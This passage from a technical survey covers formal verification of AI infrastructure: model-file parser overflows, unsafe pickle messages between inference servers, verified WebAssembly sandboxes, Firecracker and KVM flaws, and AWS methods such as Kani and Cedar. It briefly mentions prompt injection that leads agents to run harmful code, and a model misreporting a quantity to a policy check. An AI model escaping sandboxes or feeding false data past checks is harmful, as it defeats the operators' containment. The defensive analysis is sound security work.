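An example file from the library's documentation has a header of 60 bytes and one tensor, a 2 × 2 matrix of 32-bit integers at positions 0 to 16. The third check gives 2 × 2 × 32 / 8 = 16, and the fourth gives 8 + 60 + 16 = 84, which is the size of the file.

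The third check was unsafe at the time of the audit because the multiplication could overflow, and 64-bit arithmetic wraps around to zero at 2⁶⁴. Suppose the header gives a tensor the shape 2³² by 2³²:

```
ordinary arithmetic:   2³² * 2³² = 2⁶⁴ = 18,446,744,073,709,551,616 elements
64-bit arithmetic:     2³² * 2³² = 0 elements
```

A tensor with no data would then pass the check. The library is written in Rust, so reading the missing elements later causes a crash. The same mistake is more dangerous in C++. *Integer Overflow in safetensors-cpp Enables Heap Buffer Overflow via Malicious Model Files* describes an independent C++ loader that accepts a 128-byte file whose dimensions have a product of about 3.7 × 10²⁷, which wraps around to 4. A test program that relied on this result reserved 16 bytes and wrote past them. The official library rejects the file because it now stops with an error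 if a multiplication overflows.

A proof would have to establish something like this:

```
if the loader accepts a file, then for every tensor
    (product of its shape) * (bits per element) = 8 * (end - begin)
    and   8 + N + end <= file size
where all arithmetic is on ordinary whole numbers, which never wrap
```

An SMT solver could return the shape 2³² by 2³² as a counterexample for the old code. The new code is straightforward to prove correct because either the multiplication overflows and the loader rejects the file, or the 64-bit result equals the exact product.

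The stronger theorem that the loader accepts every valid file would still be false. The format allows empty tensors, which have a zero in their shape. The loader multiplies the dimensions from left to right, so it accepts the shape (0, 2³², 2³²) but rejects (2³², 2³², 0), because the product overflows before the loader reaches the zero. This is harmless, but an engineer would have to change either the code or the specification to prove the theorem.

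The unsafe multiplication also remains in a library function that builds a tensor from a shape and a buffer (Gachara, 2026, *safetensors-poc*). Gachara rated the flaw as high severity, but the library doesn't use this function to load files. To exploit the flaw, an attacker would need an application that passes an untrusted shape directly to the function. A proof that covered only file loading would not have revealed the flaw.

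### How EverParse generates a parser

EverParse, a tool from Microsoft Research, generates parsers together with proofs. An engineer describes a format in a language called 3D, which resembles C's type definitions. A tensor's position might look like this in simplified notation:

```
Position(data_size):
    begin:  64-bit number
    end:    64-bit number, where  begin <= end
                           and    end <= data_size
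                           and    end - begin >= 16
```

EverParse first checks the description itself. If the engineer left out the condition begin <= end, the subtraction in the last line could go below zero, and EverParse would reject the description. Otherwise it translates the description into F\*, the language of the HACL\* cryptographic library, and produces C code. The F\* proof covers four properties:

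- The parser never reads or writes memory that it shouldn't.
- Its arithmetic never overflows.
- It accepts exactly the inputs that match the description.
- It reads each byte at most once.

The last property rules out races between check and use, like those in NVIDIA's container toolkit. Without it, a virtual machine that shares memory with the host could enlarge a message after the host had checked its length.

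Engineers using EverParse don't have to write a new proof for each format, because it has a library of small verified parsers, such as those for a 32-bit number or two fields in a row, and general theorems about combining them. Swamy and colleagues proved that the combination is correct for any valid format description written in 3D. F\* then simplifies the combined parser into ordinary C functions, so the finished program doesn't interpret the description at run time. Users still have to trust F\*, its SMT solver, the translation to C and the C compiler.

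Users also have to trust the format description. *3DGen* (2024) uses AI models to write 3D descriptions from internet standards, and notes that people still need to review the result. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) writes access rules as an EverParse format, so the parser rejects any request that breaks them.

### Hyper-V's network switch

EverParse's best-documented use is in Hyper-V, Microsoft's hypervisor. Hyper-V's virtual switch runs in the host's operating-system kernel and carries packets between virtual machines and the network card, so a malicious customer who exploited a parsing error there could take over the host. In confidential computing, the virtual machine must also protect itself from malformed messages sent by the host.

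Swamy and colleagues replaced handwritten parsers for nearly 100 message types. They wrote 5,026 lines of 3D, from which EverParse generated 22,393 lines of C in 82 seconds on a laptop. Most of the effort probably went into working out the formats, some of which were proprietary and had changed over many years.

Microsoft would accept the new parsers only if they increased processor cycles per byte by no more than 2%. The parsers met this limit, and in some configurations they were slightly faster than the old code. The old parsers could read a byte twice, so they had to copy some messages first to be safe. The new parsers could skip those copies.

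Microsoft's security testers found no bugs in the generated parsers. Several of their fuzzers, tools that send a program large numbers of altered inputs, stopped being useful because the parsers rejected everything they sent. The testers had to generate valid messages from the 3D descriptions to reach the code behind the parsers. That code is not verified, so the switch as a whole could still have flaws. According to slides presented at the IETF, an internet standards body, EverParse's code now checks every network packet passing through Hyper-V in Windows 10, Windows 11 and the Azure cloud.

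No verified parser for GGUF or safetensors appears to be in use. *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (2025) says that companies have mainly used verified parser generators for flat network formats, in which each item has a type, a length and a value. GGUF suits EverParse better than safetensors does because GGUF's metadata is binary. The shape calculation would need special care in either format. An engineer could write it as a 3D "action", a small piece of code that runs during parsing and could keep a running product of the tensor's dimensions. EverParse proves that actions are memory-safe, but the 2022 version didn't prove that they compute the right result.

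### Unsafe messages between inference servers

Large models often run on several machines, which constantly exchange messages. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes how several AI projects received these messages through ZeroMQ, a messaging library, and passed them to pickle without checking who had sent them. Anyone who could reach the network port could therefore run code on the server. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ ports open to the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to AI services.

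The company first found the flaw in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024. In 2025 it reported almost identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied code between projects, and the vulnerable file in SGLang began with a note that it came from vLLM. In vLLM, the flaw affected only deployments that used the older "V0" engine on several machines, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-30165*.

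The projects chose different remedies. Meta switched to JSON and Modular to msgpack, a compact binary data format. NVIDIA added message authentication, which lets a server reject any message from a sender without the secret key. vLLM made a newer, safe engine the default. SGLang's first fixes were incomplete. In March 2026, CERT/CC published two more flaws of the same kind in SGLang's modules for generating images and other media and for splitting work between machines. SGLang 0.5.10 fixed them.

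### Which flaws a verified parser would prevent

A verified parser would not make pickle safe. It would prove that the program carries out the file's instructions correctly, including an attacker's instructions. The flaws in this section therefore need different remedies:

| Flaw | Remedy |
| --- | --- |
| llama.cpp: size calculation overflows | Verified parser |
| Ollama: tensor extends beyond the file | Verified parser |
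| Ollama: huge counts exhaust memory | Verified parser, if the format description limits the counts |
| safetensors: programs disagree about duplicate entries | Precise format, then a verified parser for it |
| Pickle model runs code | Data-only format |
| Inference server unpickles network messages | Data-only format and authentication |
| Ollama: anyone can create and upload models | Authentication |

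Inference servers need both remedies in the table because neither is enough alone. If the machines authenticate their messages but still use pickle, an attacker who takes over one machine gets its key and can run code on the others. If they use a data-only format without authentication, an outsider can send valid but harmful messages, such as false results that appear to come from another machine. A verified parser would add a third layer of protection, since an authenticated machine can send malformed data after a break-in.

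Moving model files from pickle to safetensors brings most of the security benefit, and verifying the safetensors parser would add less. The known faults in the official safetensors library can make programs crash or interpret the same file differently, while a malicious pickle file can run an attacker's code as soon as it is loaded. The case for a verified parser is stronger for GGUF, where developers have repeatedly had to fix memory errors in the same loaders.

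A safe format for weights also doesn't protect users from other files in a model's repository. Some repositories include Python code that defines the model's design, and Hugging Face's libraries are supposed to run it only if the user agrees. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports three flaws, published in July 2026, that let a repository run its code without permission. Users who need such code have to review it or run it where it can do little damage.

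## Verified sandboxes for untrusted code

AI services often run code that nobody has reviewed. When a chatbot analyses a spreadsheet, it usually writes a short Python program and runs it on the provider's servers. Coding agents run much larger programs, and customers upload their own. Even an innocent request can lead to harmful code, because a web page or file that the model reads may contain an attacker's instructions. Some services also load plug-ins. *TrustMee* (2026), for example, describes an attestation service that uses a separate plug-in to check each type of hardware and does not have to trust the plug-ins.

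A sandbox keeps untrusted code from reaching other users' data or the host machine. Researchers have verified several parts of sandboxes based on WebAssembly, a portable instruction format, but AI providers mostly rely on containers and virtual machines that have no comparable proof.

### WebAssembly's memory rule

In 1993 Wahbe and colleagues introduced software fault isolation, in which extra instructions keep a program's memory accesses and jumps inside its own region. This lets several untrusted programs share one process. *Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing using WebAssembly* (Bosamiya, Lim and Parno, 2022) reports that calling a sandboxed program takes little longer than an ordinary function call. Fastly, a cloud company, advertised that it could run tens of thousands of WebAssembly programs in a single process.

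Developers first compile a program from a language such as C or Rust to WebAssembly. The host then compiles the WebAssembly to machine code and adds the protection. A WebAssembly program never handles real memory addresses. It refers to positions in its own memory, which start at zero. Each access adds a 32-bit index, which the program calculates as it runs, to a 32-bit offset fixed in the instruction:

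```
address = base + index + offset

index  <= 2³² - 1
offset <= 2³² - 1
index + offset <= 2³³ - 2,  which is less than 8 GiB
```

The host reserves 8 GiB of addresses starting at the base. The program can use at most the first 4 GiB, and the host marks the rest as inaccessible. If the program uses too large an index, the access lands in the inaccessible part and the processor stops it, so the machine code doesn't have to compare each address with a limit. The reservation uses up addresses but hardly any physical memory.

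The program also must not jump past its own safety instructions. WebAssembly has no instruction for jumping to an arbitrary address, and a program that chooses a function at run time has to select it from a table of valid functions.

### Faults in the compiler, runtime and system interface

The memory rule works only if the compiler limits the index to 32 bits. *Lightweight, Modular Verification for WebAssembly-to-Native Instruction Selection* (VanHattum, Pardeshi and colleagues, 2024) describes a fault in Cranelift, the compiler in the widely used WebAssembly runtime Wasmtime. For one combination of operations, Cranelift applied the limit one step too early, so the final index could have three extra bits. A program could then read and write memory between 6 and 34 GB away from its sandbox. The flaw, since fixed, had a severity score of 9.9 out of 10.

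Wasmtime's developers have fixed several more such faults this year. Crichton's *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-04-09* (2026) lists 12 advisories, and the two critical ones concern compilers. The Bytecode Alliance, the industry group behind Wasmtime, explains in *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) that its members found a significant set of flaws in three weeks with AI tools. The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) reported two more in Cranelift in October, and OffSeq's *wasmtime · Cranelift* (2026) lists another from December 4. The number of flaws found partly reflects better tools for finding them, but it also shows how much the sandbox depends on an unverified compiler.

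The runtime is the program that sets up the sandbox's memory and handles its requests to the operating system. Most runtimes offer a standard set of calls, the WebAssembly System Interface (WASI). When a sandboxed program tries to read a file, the runtime has to check the file's location and the memory that will receive the data. The operating system cannot do this because it treats all the sandboxes in a process as one program. In one runtime, Wasmer, a file operation checked a path correctly but then gave the operating system the original, unchecked path, although eight similar operations handled it properly.

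### VeriWasm checks the compiled program

Cranelift's size, about 200,000 lines of code according to *Debugging Performance Issues in WebAssembly Runtimes via Mutation-based Inference* (2026), makes a full proof daunting. In *Доверя́й, но проверя́й* ("Trust, but verify"), Johnson, Thien and colleagues avoided this problem by checking each compiled program. Their tool, VeriWasm, resembles translation validation but has an easier task, because it only has to show that the machine code stays inside its sandbox, without comparing it with the original program.

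VeriWasm goes through the machine code and records what it knows about each register. A register may hold the sandbox's base address, a number below 2³², or something unknown:

```
index := lowest 32 bits of index       index is now below 2³²
value := memory[base + index + 72]     VeriWasm accepts this access
```

Without the first line, the index would be unknown and VeriWasm would reject the program. After a function call, VeriWasm assumes that the function may have changed any register, so the code has to limit the index again. VeriWasm applies similar rules to the stack, global variables and jumps.

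The tool caught all 11 bugs collected from earlier sandboxes and from Lucet, the compiler Fastly used at the time. It also accepted all 119 harmless programs, including 103 from Fastly's customers. The check runs before the program starts, so it doesn't slow the program down. It took a median of 1.7 seconds, but more than three minutes for one customer's program. This is too slow for just-in-time compilers, which compile code while the user waits. *SafeJIT* (2026) presents a just-in-time engine verified down to the machine code.

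Johnson and colleagues proved in Coq that any program their analysis accepts stays inside its sandbox. While working on the proof, they found four checks missing from an early version of their tool, VeriWasm. But the proof relies on a simplified model of x86 code and doesn't cover the program that decodes the machine instructions. Bosamiya and colleagues point out that VeriWasm later missed a real flaw in Lucet and Wasmtime because its specification handled signed numbers incorrectly. The last release listed on Lib.rs's *VeriWasm* page (2021) is from October 2021.

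### A verified compiler and one that relies on Rust

Bosamiya and colleagues built two compilers that produce only sandboxed code. They verified the first, vWasm, in F\*. Its theorem has roughly this form:

```
for every program P and every number of steps n
    the first n steps of vWasm(P) stay inside the sandbox
```

vWasm's theorem covers malicious programs because, unlike CompCert's, it is not limited to source programs without undefined behaviour. However, it does not guarantee that the compiled program computes the right answer. When the researchers tested vWasm with random programs, they found more than 15 errors that produced wrong results, but none of the errors could break the sandbox.

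This narrower goal saved a lot of work because the researchers had to verify only the stage that adds the protection, not the earlier ones. The verified stage usually clears the high bits of an index, so an out-of-range access reaches some other part of the program's own memory. The WebAssembly standard requires the program to stop instead. vWasm's approach protects the host, but a faulty program may continue running with corrupted data.

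The second compiler, rWasm, translates WebAssembly into Rust and forbids Rust's "unsafe" features. It needs no new proof because the Rust compiler rejects any code that could access memory outside the sandbox. A bug in rWasm can produce a wrong answer, but it can't let code escape the sandbox unless the Rust compiler also has a bug.

| | vWasm | rWasm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Development time | About two person-years | One person-month |
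| Speed of compiled programs | 3.5 to 7.5 times slower than with other compilers | 3% to 26% slower than with three leading compilers |
| Image conversion, compared with ordinary machine code | 3.8 times as long | 1.3 times as long |
| Mean time to compile a benchmark | 16 seconds | 137 seconds |
| Main trusted software | F\*, its SMT solver, OCaml and an assembler | The Rust compiler |

Nearly all of the slowdown in vWasm's programs came from its simple, unverified optimiser. When the researchers turned off the verified stage, the running time changed by only 0.2%. A better optimiser would need no new proofs.

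Both compilers also passed a practical test with an old image library with a known memory error. A malicious file crashed the ordinary version in a way that could have let an attacker run code. In the sandboxed versions, the library stopped but the main program kept running.

rWasm seems the better choice for most services, since it took about a twenty-fourth of the work and its programs run much faster. Its weakness is that the Rust compiler is large and has no correctness proof.

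### WaVe verifies the system interface

A perfectly confined program can still do damage if the runtime opens the wrong file for it. Johnson, Laufer and colleagues, in *WaVe*, verified a runtime with 45 standard WASI calls, plus calls for network connections. WaVe's proof establishes three properties:

- Every memory access that the runtime makes for a program stays in that program's memory.
- Every file that the program reaches lies in its assigned folder.
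- Every network connection goes to an address on a list that the program can't change.

The last property would be particularly useful for AI agents. A service could let an agent's code query a database but stop it from sending the results anywhere else.

The file rule shows how much detail such a proof needs. WaVe keeps a count of a path's depth, adding one for each folder the path enters and subtracting one for each step up. The proof requires that this count never fall below zero, because checking only the final count could miss a path that leaves the assigned folder and then enters a different one. It also requires WaVe to resolve symbolic links, which redirect one path to another, before checking the count.

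The specification is short because it describes only the operating system's effects that matter for security. For a request to read a file, it specifies which file the system may read and which bytes of memory it may change, but not how the system stores files. The security policy takes 43 lines, and the descriptions of Linux and macOS take 567. Prusti, a verifier for Rust, then checks the runtime against them.

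WaVe's calls took 1.1 to 4.1 times as long as direct calls to the operating system, and Wasmtime's took 1.6 to 3.7 times as long. In a database test, sandboxed calls took 11% longer than direct ones with WaVe and 59% longer with Wasmtime. Johnson and colleagues attribute WaVe's speed largely to its simple code, though Wasmtime also supports features that WaVe lacks.

WaVe's developers found integer overflows in two other runtimes, Wasmer and WAMR. Random tests also showed that Wasmer sometimes let programs write to files they had opened only for reading. Testing found one bug in WaVe, a failure to close a folder when a sandbox shut down. This could eventually use up the host's limit on open files, but it did not break isolation.

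In principle, a service could combine WaVe with VeriWasm to cover both the compiled program and its requests. It would still have to trust the operating system, and WaVe allows only one thread per sandbox. Nobody seems to maintain WaVe, since Ecosyste.ms' *WaVe* dates its last code change to October 2023.

### Proofs about Cranelift's rules

A more practical approach may be to verify part of a compiler that companies already use. Cranelift translates each operation into machine instructions using rules written in a small language called ISLE. VanHattum and colleagues built a tool, Crocus, that uses an SMT solver to check whether the two sides of a rule always give the same result. They applied it to the rules for whole-number arithmetic on 64-bit Arm processors. Crocus reproduced three known bugs, including the one with the 9.9 severity score, and helped find two new ones.

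Cranelift often applies ten or more rules in a row, and with Crocus an engineer has to specify every intermediate step. *Scaling Instruction-Selection Verification against Authoritative ISA Semantics* (McLoughlin, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor to Crocus called Arrival, which checks whole chains of rules and so needs far fewer specifications. Arrival also covers memory accesses and floating-point arithmetic. Its descriptions of the machine instructions come mostly from Arm's formal specification, which reduces the risk of an error like VeriWasm's.

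Arrival proved 10,807 of 10,834 cases. The solver ran out of time on the other 27, which include some divisions, even with a limit of four hours per case. With a one-minute limit, the whole run left 55 cases undecided but took only ten minutes on a desktop computer, so developers could repeat it every night. The proofs don't slow down compiled programs.

Arrival also found a bug in a chain of 12 rules for division. An 8-bit signed number can be at most 127, so −128 divided by −1 has no valid result and the program should stop. Cranelift checked for this case by subtracting 1 from −128 and testing for overflow, but it used 32-bit subtraction, where −129 is a valid number, so the program continued with a wrong answer. The bug did not affect WebAssembly sandboxes, because WebAssembly has no 8-bit division, but it could affect other users of Cranelift.

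Arrival's proofs don't cover jumps, vector instructions, Cranelift's general optimisations or other types of processor. Two of this year's flaws were probably outside the proofs. The critical Cranelift flaw from April affected memory accesses on 64-bit Arm, but JuliaLang's *Wasmtime* notes that it concerned only programs with 64-bit memories, which aren't in the version of WebAssembly that Arrival covers. Wasmtime's default protection against Spectre also blocked it. The December flaw concerned how far jumps can reach.

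It's also unclear whether Wasmtime's developers use these tools regularly. Wasmtime's documentation page *Crate crocus* calls Crocus a prototype, and in *The new rule verifier*, Jang (2026) asked the developers in January about plans to add Arrival.

### Containers, gVisor and Firecracker

Most providers want to run ordinary Linux programs without recompiling them, so they use other kinds of sandbox. Google's gVisor is a Go program that imitates Linux and handles most of a container's system calls itself. AWS's Firecracker uses Linux's KVM to run each workload in a micro virtual machine with very few virtual devices.

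| Sandbox | What separates the code from the host | Main software that must be correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Container | The host's operating-system kernel | Linux |
| gVisor | An imitation of Linux in front of the real one | gVisor and the parts of Linux it uses |
| Firecracker | A virtual machine | KVM and Firecracker |
| WebAssembly | Instructions added by a compiler | Compiler, runtime and system interface |

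A container offers the weakest protection of the four, because its programs can send requests directly to the host's operating-system kernel. Firecracker adds a second barrier in case an attacker takes control of its process. A helper program first limits the files and resources the process can reach, then gives up its own privileges and starts Firecracker (antiTree, 2026, *Firecracker, io_uring and validating layers of defense*).

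This second barrier doesn't help if the flaw is in KVM. The cloud company Vercel runs customers' programs, including code written by AI agents, in Firecracker. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) reports that Vercel confirmed a previously unknown KVM flaw in October. The researcher who found it said it let an attacker inside a virtual machine take full control of the host. AWS has applied lightweight formal methods to parts of Firecracker, but that work would not cover a flaw in KVM. A verified hypervisor could help more, since it addresses the layer below Firecracker.

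WebAssembly sandboxes start faster and need less memory than virtual machines, but they often share a process, which makes Spectre-style leaks harder to prevent. Bosamiya and colleagues exclude these leaks and denial of service from their guarantees. A provider with hostile customers could run WebAssembly inside a micro virtual machine, so an attacker would need a flaw in both.

### Python and GPU workloads

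The Pyodide project compiles the Python interpreter to WebAssembly, which lets Python code run there largely as usual, though packages that contain C or C++ need special versions. A proof about memory would not make this setup completely safe, because the host decides which of its own functions the Python code may call. Underhill (2026, *DEF CON 34*) reports that flaws in Pyodide sandboxes affected seven products and may have exposed sensitive resources on the host.

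Memory is another limit. A sandbox with 4 GiB can hold at most about two billion 16-bit weights, too few for most language models. WebAssembly's newer 64-bit memories remove this limit, but no reserved region could cover every address that a 64-bit index can reach. The compiler therefore has to add explicit checks again, which slow the program and create more opportunities for compiler mistakes.

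WebAssembly is poorly suited to sandboxing GPU work. Its memory rule restricts code on the CPU but has no effect on GPU kernels. The standard WASI calls don't give access to a GPU, and PyTorch relies on NVIDIA's Linux driver. The host can instead offer a function that runs a model for the program, as the proposed wasi-nn extension does. This is reasonably safe if the host chooses the model and its GPU kernels, because the untrusted program only supplies data.

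The arrangement fails if users supply their own GPU kernels, for example to train models or test GPU code written by an AI agent. gVisor can pass a container's requests to NVIDIA's driver, but this leaves flaws in the driver exposed to code in the container. A virtual machine with its own GPU keeps the driver inside the guest, though the host must still confine the GPU itself.

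## Lightweight formal methods in cloud services and cluster managers

A full proof is practical for a small program that rarely changes, such as a cipher. AI companies also depend on storage services, job schedulers and cluster managers, which run on many machines and change constantly. Engineers can check this software with lightweight formal methods, such as modeling its design, testing its code against a simple formal description, or proving a property up to a fixed bound. These checks can miss faults, but they take much less work than a full proof and can run automatically on every change. AWS has documented its use of these methods in unusual detail.

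### Design models in TLA+ and P

AWS engineers have used formal specification and model checking since 2011, according to Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2015). They mainly used TLA+, a mathematical language for describing the states a system can be in and the steps between them. A model checker explores every state that a small version of the system can reach, for example one with three machines and two messages. If it reaches a state that breaks a stated rule, it prints the steps that led there. Small models are useful because many faults in distributed systems need an unusual order of events but only a few machines.

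*Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) reports that many AWS engineers found TLA+ hard to learn because it looks more like mathematics than programming. Since 2019 the company has also developed P, a language in which programmers describe a system as state machines that send each other messages. The team behind S3, AWS's storage service, used P when it changed S3 so that a read always returns the latest completed write. The models exposed several design faults early in development. Models in P and TLA+ also showed that engineers could safely speed up distributed commits in the Aurora database by reducing them from two network round trips to one and a half.

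Code can still depart from a correct design. In 2023 AWS built PObserve, which checks logs from tests or the live service against the P model and reports any behaviour that violates the model. It can find faults only in the runs it checks.

### ShardStore and its reference models

ShardStore manages the disks in S3's storage servers. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes how AWS checked ShardStore's 44,048 lines of Rust while a team was still developing them. For each component they covered, the engineers wrote a reference model, a much simpler program that should give the same answers. ShardStore's index, for example, is an elaborate structure stored partly on disk, and its reference model is an ordinary hash table. The reference models total 450 lines.

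A test generates a random sequence of operations and applies each one to both programs:

```
put(7, "x")     store "x" under key 7
reclaim         recover unused disk space
restart
get(7)          both programs must return "x"
```

Recovering space and restarting should not change any stored value, so if a value differs afterwards, there is a fault. AWS runs tens of millions of sequences of such operations before every release.

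The rule for crashes is weaker, because a crash is allowed to destroy data that has not reached the disk. ShardStore can report whether a write is permanent, so the test simulates a crash and checks that every write reported as permanent survives. To test concurrent operations, the engineers used Loom and Shuttle, which control the order in which threads run. Loom tries every order in small pieces of code, and Shuttle tries random orders in larger tests.

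| Kind of run | Lines of checking code | Faults prevented |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One operation at a time | 4,860 | 5 |
| With crashes | 2,661 | 5 |
| Concurrent operations | 901 | 6 |

One of the crash faults required an unlikely match between bytes. Each chunk of data on disk begins with a two-byte marker and a random identifier, and ends with the same identifier. In the failing test, the end of one identifier spilled onto a second page, and a crash wiped out that page. ShardStore then wrote a new chunk there, and its marker matched the lost bytes. The routine that recovers space therefore treated the damaged chunk as intact, skipped the new chunk and lost its data.

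The tools also shorten failing sequences automatically, which makes them easier for engineers to understand. They reduced one failure from 61 operations with nine crashes to six operations with one crash.

Two specialists each spent nine months on the first version of ShardStore's validation work and a third spent three months, for a total of 21 person-months. Bornholt and colleagues compare this effort with VeriBetrKV, a verified key-value store that needed seven lines of proof for every line of code. At that ratio, ShardStore would have needed about 300,000 lines of proof. ShardStore's own engineers, who had no experience of formal methods, soon took over most of the maintenance of the validation work.

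The 16 faults are good evidence that the method finds errors conventional tests miss, but the number of faults remaining is unknown. Two of the 16 were mistakes in the reference models. The tests missed a fault in code that runs only when data is not in a cache, because every test used a very large cache. A reviewer found that fault by reading the code. AWS had no effective way to test crashes during concurrent operations.

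### Bounded proofs with Kani

Kani, AWS's open-source model checker for Rust, checks production code directly. An engineer writes something like a unit test but leaves the inputs unspecified, and Kani uses a solver to search for any input that breaks an assertion or crashes the program. Kani replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of its body and checks that the loop finishes within that many iterations. If this check succeeds, the result covers every input the test allows. Otherwise, it covers only runs that stay within that limit.

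*Kani* (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) shows how slow it can be to check a loop by copying it repeatedly. Its example is a function from Firecracker, AWS's program for running micro virtual machines, that finds the greatest common divisor of two 64-bit numbers. The loop runs at most 93 times, so 94 copies are enough in principle, but the check had not finished after an hour. When the researchers supplied a loop invariant, which states that each pass preserves the numbers' common divisors, Kani no longer had to copy the loop and finished in 0.54 seconds. The function's final guarantee was only that the result is positive, because the solver could not derive the full statement about divisors.

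Firecracker's developers run 34 Kani proofs on every code change, which takes 21 minutes. Some cover the rate limiter, which stops one guest virtual machine from using more than its share of the disk or network. The limiter's behaviour depends on the exact time of each request, so for the proofs the engineers replaced the system clock with one that can return any sequence of times that never goes backwards. AWS's *How Open Source Projects are Using Kani to Write Better Software* reports five bugs in the limiter, one of which let a guest exceed its limit by up to 0.01%. Other proofs cover virtio, the interface through which a guest uses virtual devices. They let the guest's memory contain any data, as if the guest were hostile, and they exposed a way for a guest to crash Firecracker during start-up.

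Kani can find faults that random tests rarely reach. In s2n-quic, AWS's implementation of the QUIC network protocol, Kani took 20 seconds to find a failure that more than 16 million random runs missed in a function that fits data into packets.

The virtio proofs cover only the code and properties that the engineers chose, and within that scope Brooker and Desai write that they hold "no matter what the guest attempts to do". AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes a flaw, reported by Anthropic, in another part of Firecracker's virtio code. A guest's administrator could make Firecracker write outside its memory, and perhaps run code on the host, by changing a device's settings after activating it. The flaw was in an optional feature and affected no AWS service. Kani also cannot check concurrent code, which rules out much of a cluster manager.

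### Cedar's model and its tests

Cedar is AWS's open-source language for access policies. A policy either permits or forbids certain requests, and Cedar combines the policies with a simple rule:

```
if    at least one permit policy applies
and   no forbid policy applies
then  allow the request
else  deny it
```

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that AWS wrote Cedar twice. The Lean version has 1,673 lines and serves as the specification. AWS proved in Lean that a forbid policy always overrides permit policies, that the order of policies doesn't matter, and that a policy approved by Cedar's validator never causes a type error. Customers use the Rust version, which has 15,693 lines. The team thought Rust verification tools were not yet good enough to prove this version correct, so it tests whether the two versions agree, running each test on randomly generated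 policies and requests for six hours a day.

The proofs exposed four bugs and the tests another 21. Lean accepts a function only if it always finishes. While trying to prove this for the validator, the team found that it could run forever on certain inputs that random tests would almost never have produced.

Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the tests missed. In one, the Rust code wrongly evaluated the operator that policies use to check whether someone belongs to a group. Such an error could grant access to the wrong person. The proofs could not rule it out because they cover only the Lean version. Delmas and colleagues later used Kani to find another bug, which could crash the Rust code.

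### Questions about access policies

Cedar has no loops, so a tool can translate policies into formulas for an SMT solver. The solver can then compare two versions of a policy by searching for a request that one allows and the other denies. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example about an AI agent that grants bulk discounts:

```
old:   allow if quantity >= 50
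       unless the order contains a limited edition

new:   allow if quantity >= 50
       unless the order contains a limited edition and quantity > 200
```

The extra condition makes the exception narrower, even though it looks like a restriction. An order for 73 limited-edition items, which was forbidden before, is now allowed. An AI company could use the same technique to check whether any sequence of group memberships lets a contractor download a model's weights.

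The translation could contain errors. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) presents a verified translator and uses it to prove five of AWS's policy analyses correct in Lean. Once the translator was built, the five proofs took one working day. The solver typically takes less than 40 milliseconds per question. The analyses found possible mistakes in three of eight example applications.

AgentCore, AWS's platform for AI agents, is one of the few AI products that already use these methods. It checks each tool call against Cedar policies before the call reaches the tool. The check happens outside the model, so a malicious prompt cannot make the model skip it. But it covers only calls that pass through AWS's gateway, and some of the data it relies on comes from the model. For example, in a policy that grants discounts based on customer status and order quantity, the status comes from a signed token but the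 quantity comes from the model. If the model reported 60 items for an order of 10, the policy would grant the discount unless the tool checked the quantity itself.

### Anvil's fully verified controllers

Kubernetes, which many AI companies use to run their clusters, consists largely of controllers. A controller repeatedly compares the cluster's actual state with the desired one and acts on any difference. If an operator asks for three copies of a server and only two are running, the controller starts another. The controller may crash partway through this process or act on outdated information. *Automatic Reliability Testing For Cluster Management Controllers* (2022) reports 46 serious bugs in ten popular controllers. *Garen* (2026) examines 51 consistency bugs in Kubernetes controllers and finds that developers often reject proposed fixes because the changes would slow the system down or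 break existing software.

*Anvil* (2024) takes the opposite approach to AWS's lightweight checks and proves controllers correct in full. Sun (2025) calls the specification eventually stable reconciliation. In plain notation:

```
if    from some time on, the desired state never changes
then  from some later time on, the cluster always matches it
```

Anvil's proofs establish a liveness property for Kubernetes controllers, meaning that something good eventually happens. Most earlier proofs about distributed systems concerned safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. A test cannot settle a liveness property by waiting, because the cluster might still recover a minute later. Anvil's proofs show that the controller makes progress from any state once faults and interference have stopped, and that they eventually stop. The second part depends on assumptions about the network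 and the rest of Kubernetes.

The researchers verified three controllers, which manage ZooKeeper, RabbitMQ and Fluent Bit. The verified controllers are comparable to widely used unverified ones in features and speed, which shows that full proofs are possible for some cluster software. However, the theorem sets no time limit and does not by itself rule out harmful states along the way, so a controller could satisfy it and still briefly delete a server that was in use.

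*Kivi*, by Liu, Lim and colleagues, models Kubernetes controllers together with their configurations and checks every order of events in the model. Operators can use it to look for combinations of settings that are dangerous even when each controller works as intended.

### A model of a cache allocator

These methods would suit the bookkeeping for vLLM's shared key-value cache. The design below is invented and simpler than vLLM's. A request can take a free block, or share a block with another request from the same user that has the same opening text. The allocator counts the requests using each block, and a block is free when its count is zero.

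```
take(r):    choose a block b with count[b] = 0
            count[b] := 1;  add b to uses[r]

find(r):    choose a block b in use by a request
            with the same user and opening text
            found[r] := b

claim(r):   b := found[r]
            count[b] := count[b] + 1;  add b to uses[r]

end(r):     for each b in uses[r]:  count[b] := count[b] - 1
            empty uses[r]
```

The invariant is that no block belongs to two users:

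```
if b is in uses[r] and b is in uses[s], then r and s have the same user
```

A model checker would find a violation with a single block and three requests, two from Alice (A1 and A2) and one from Bob (B1):

| Step | Count afterwards | Requests using the block |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 takes the block | 1 | A1 |
| A2 finds the block | 1 | A1 |
| A1 ends | 0 | None |
| B1 takes the block | 1 | B1 |
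| A2 claims the block | 2 | B1 and A2 |

The GPU would now answer Alice's second request using Bob's conversation. The fault appears only if two other events happen between "find" and "claim", so ordinary tests could easily miss it. Combining "find" and "claim" into one step fixes the fault. After A1 ends, the count is then 1, so Bob cannot take the block.

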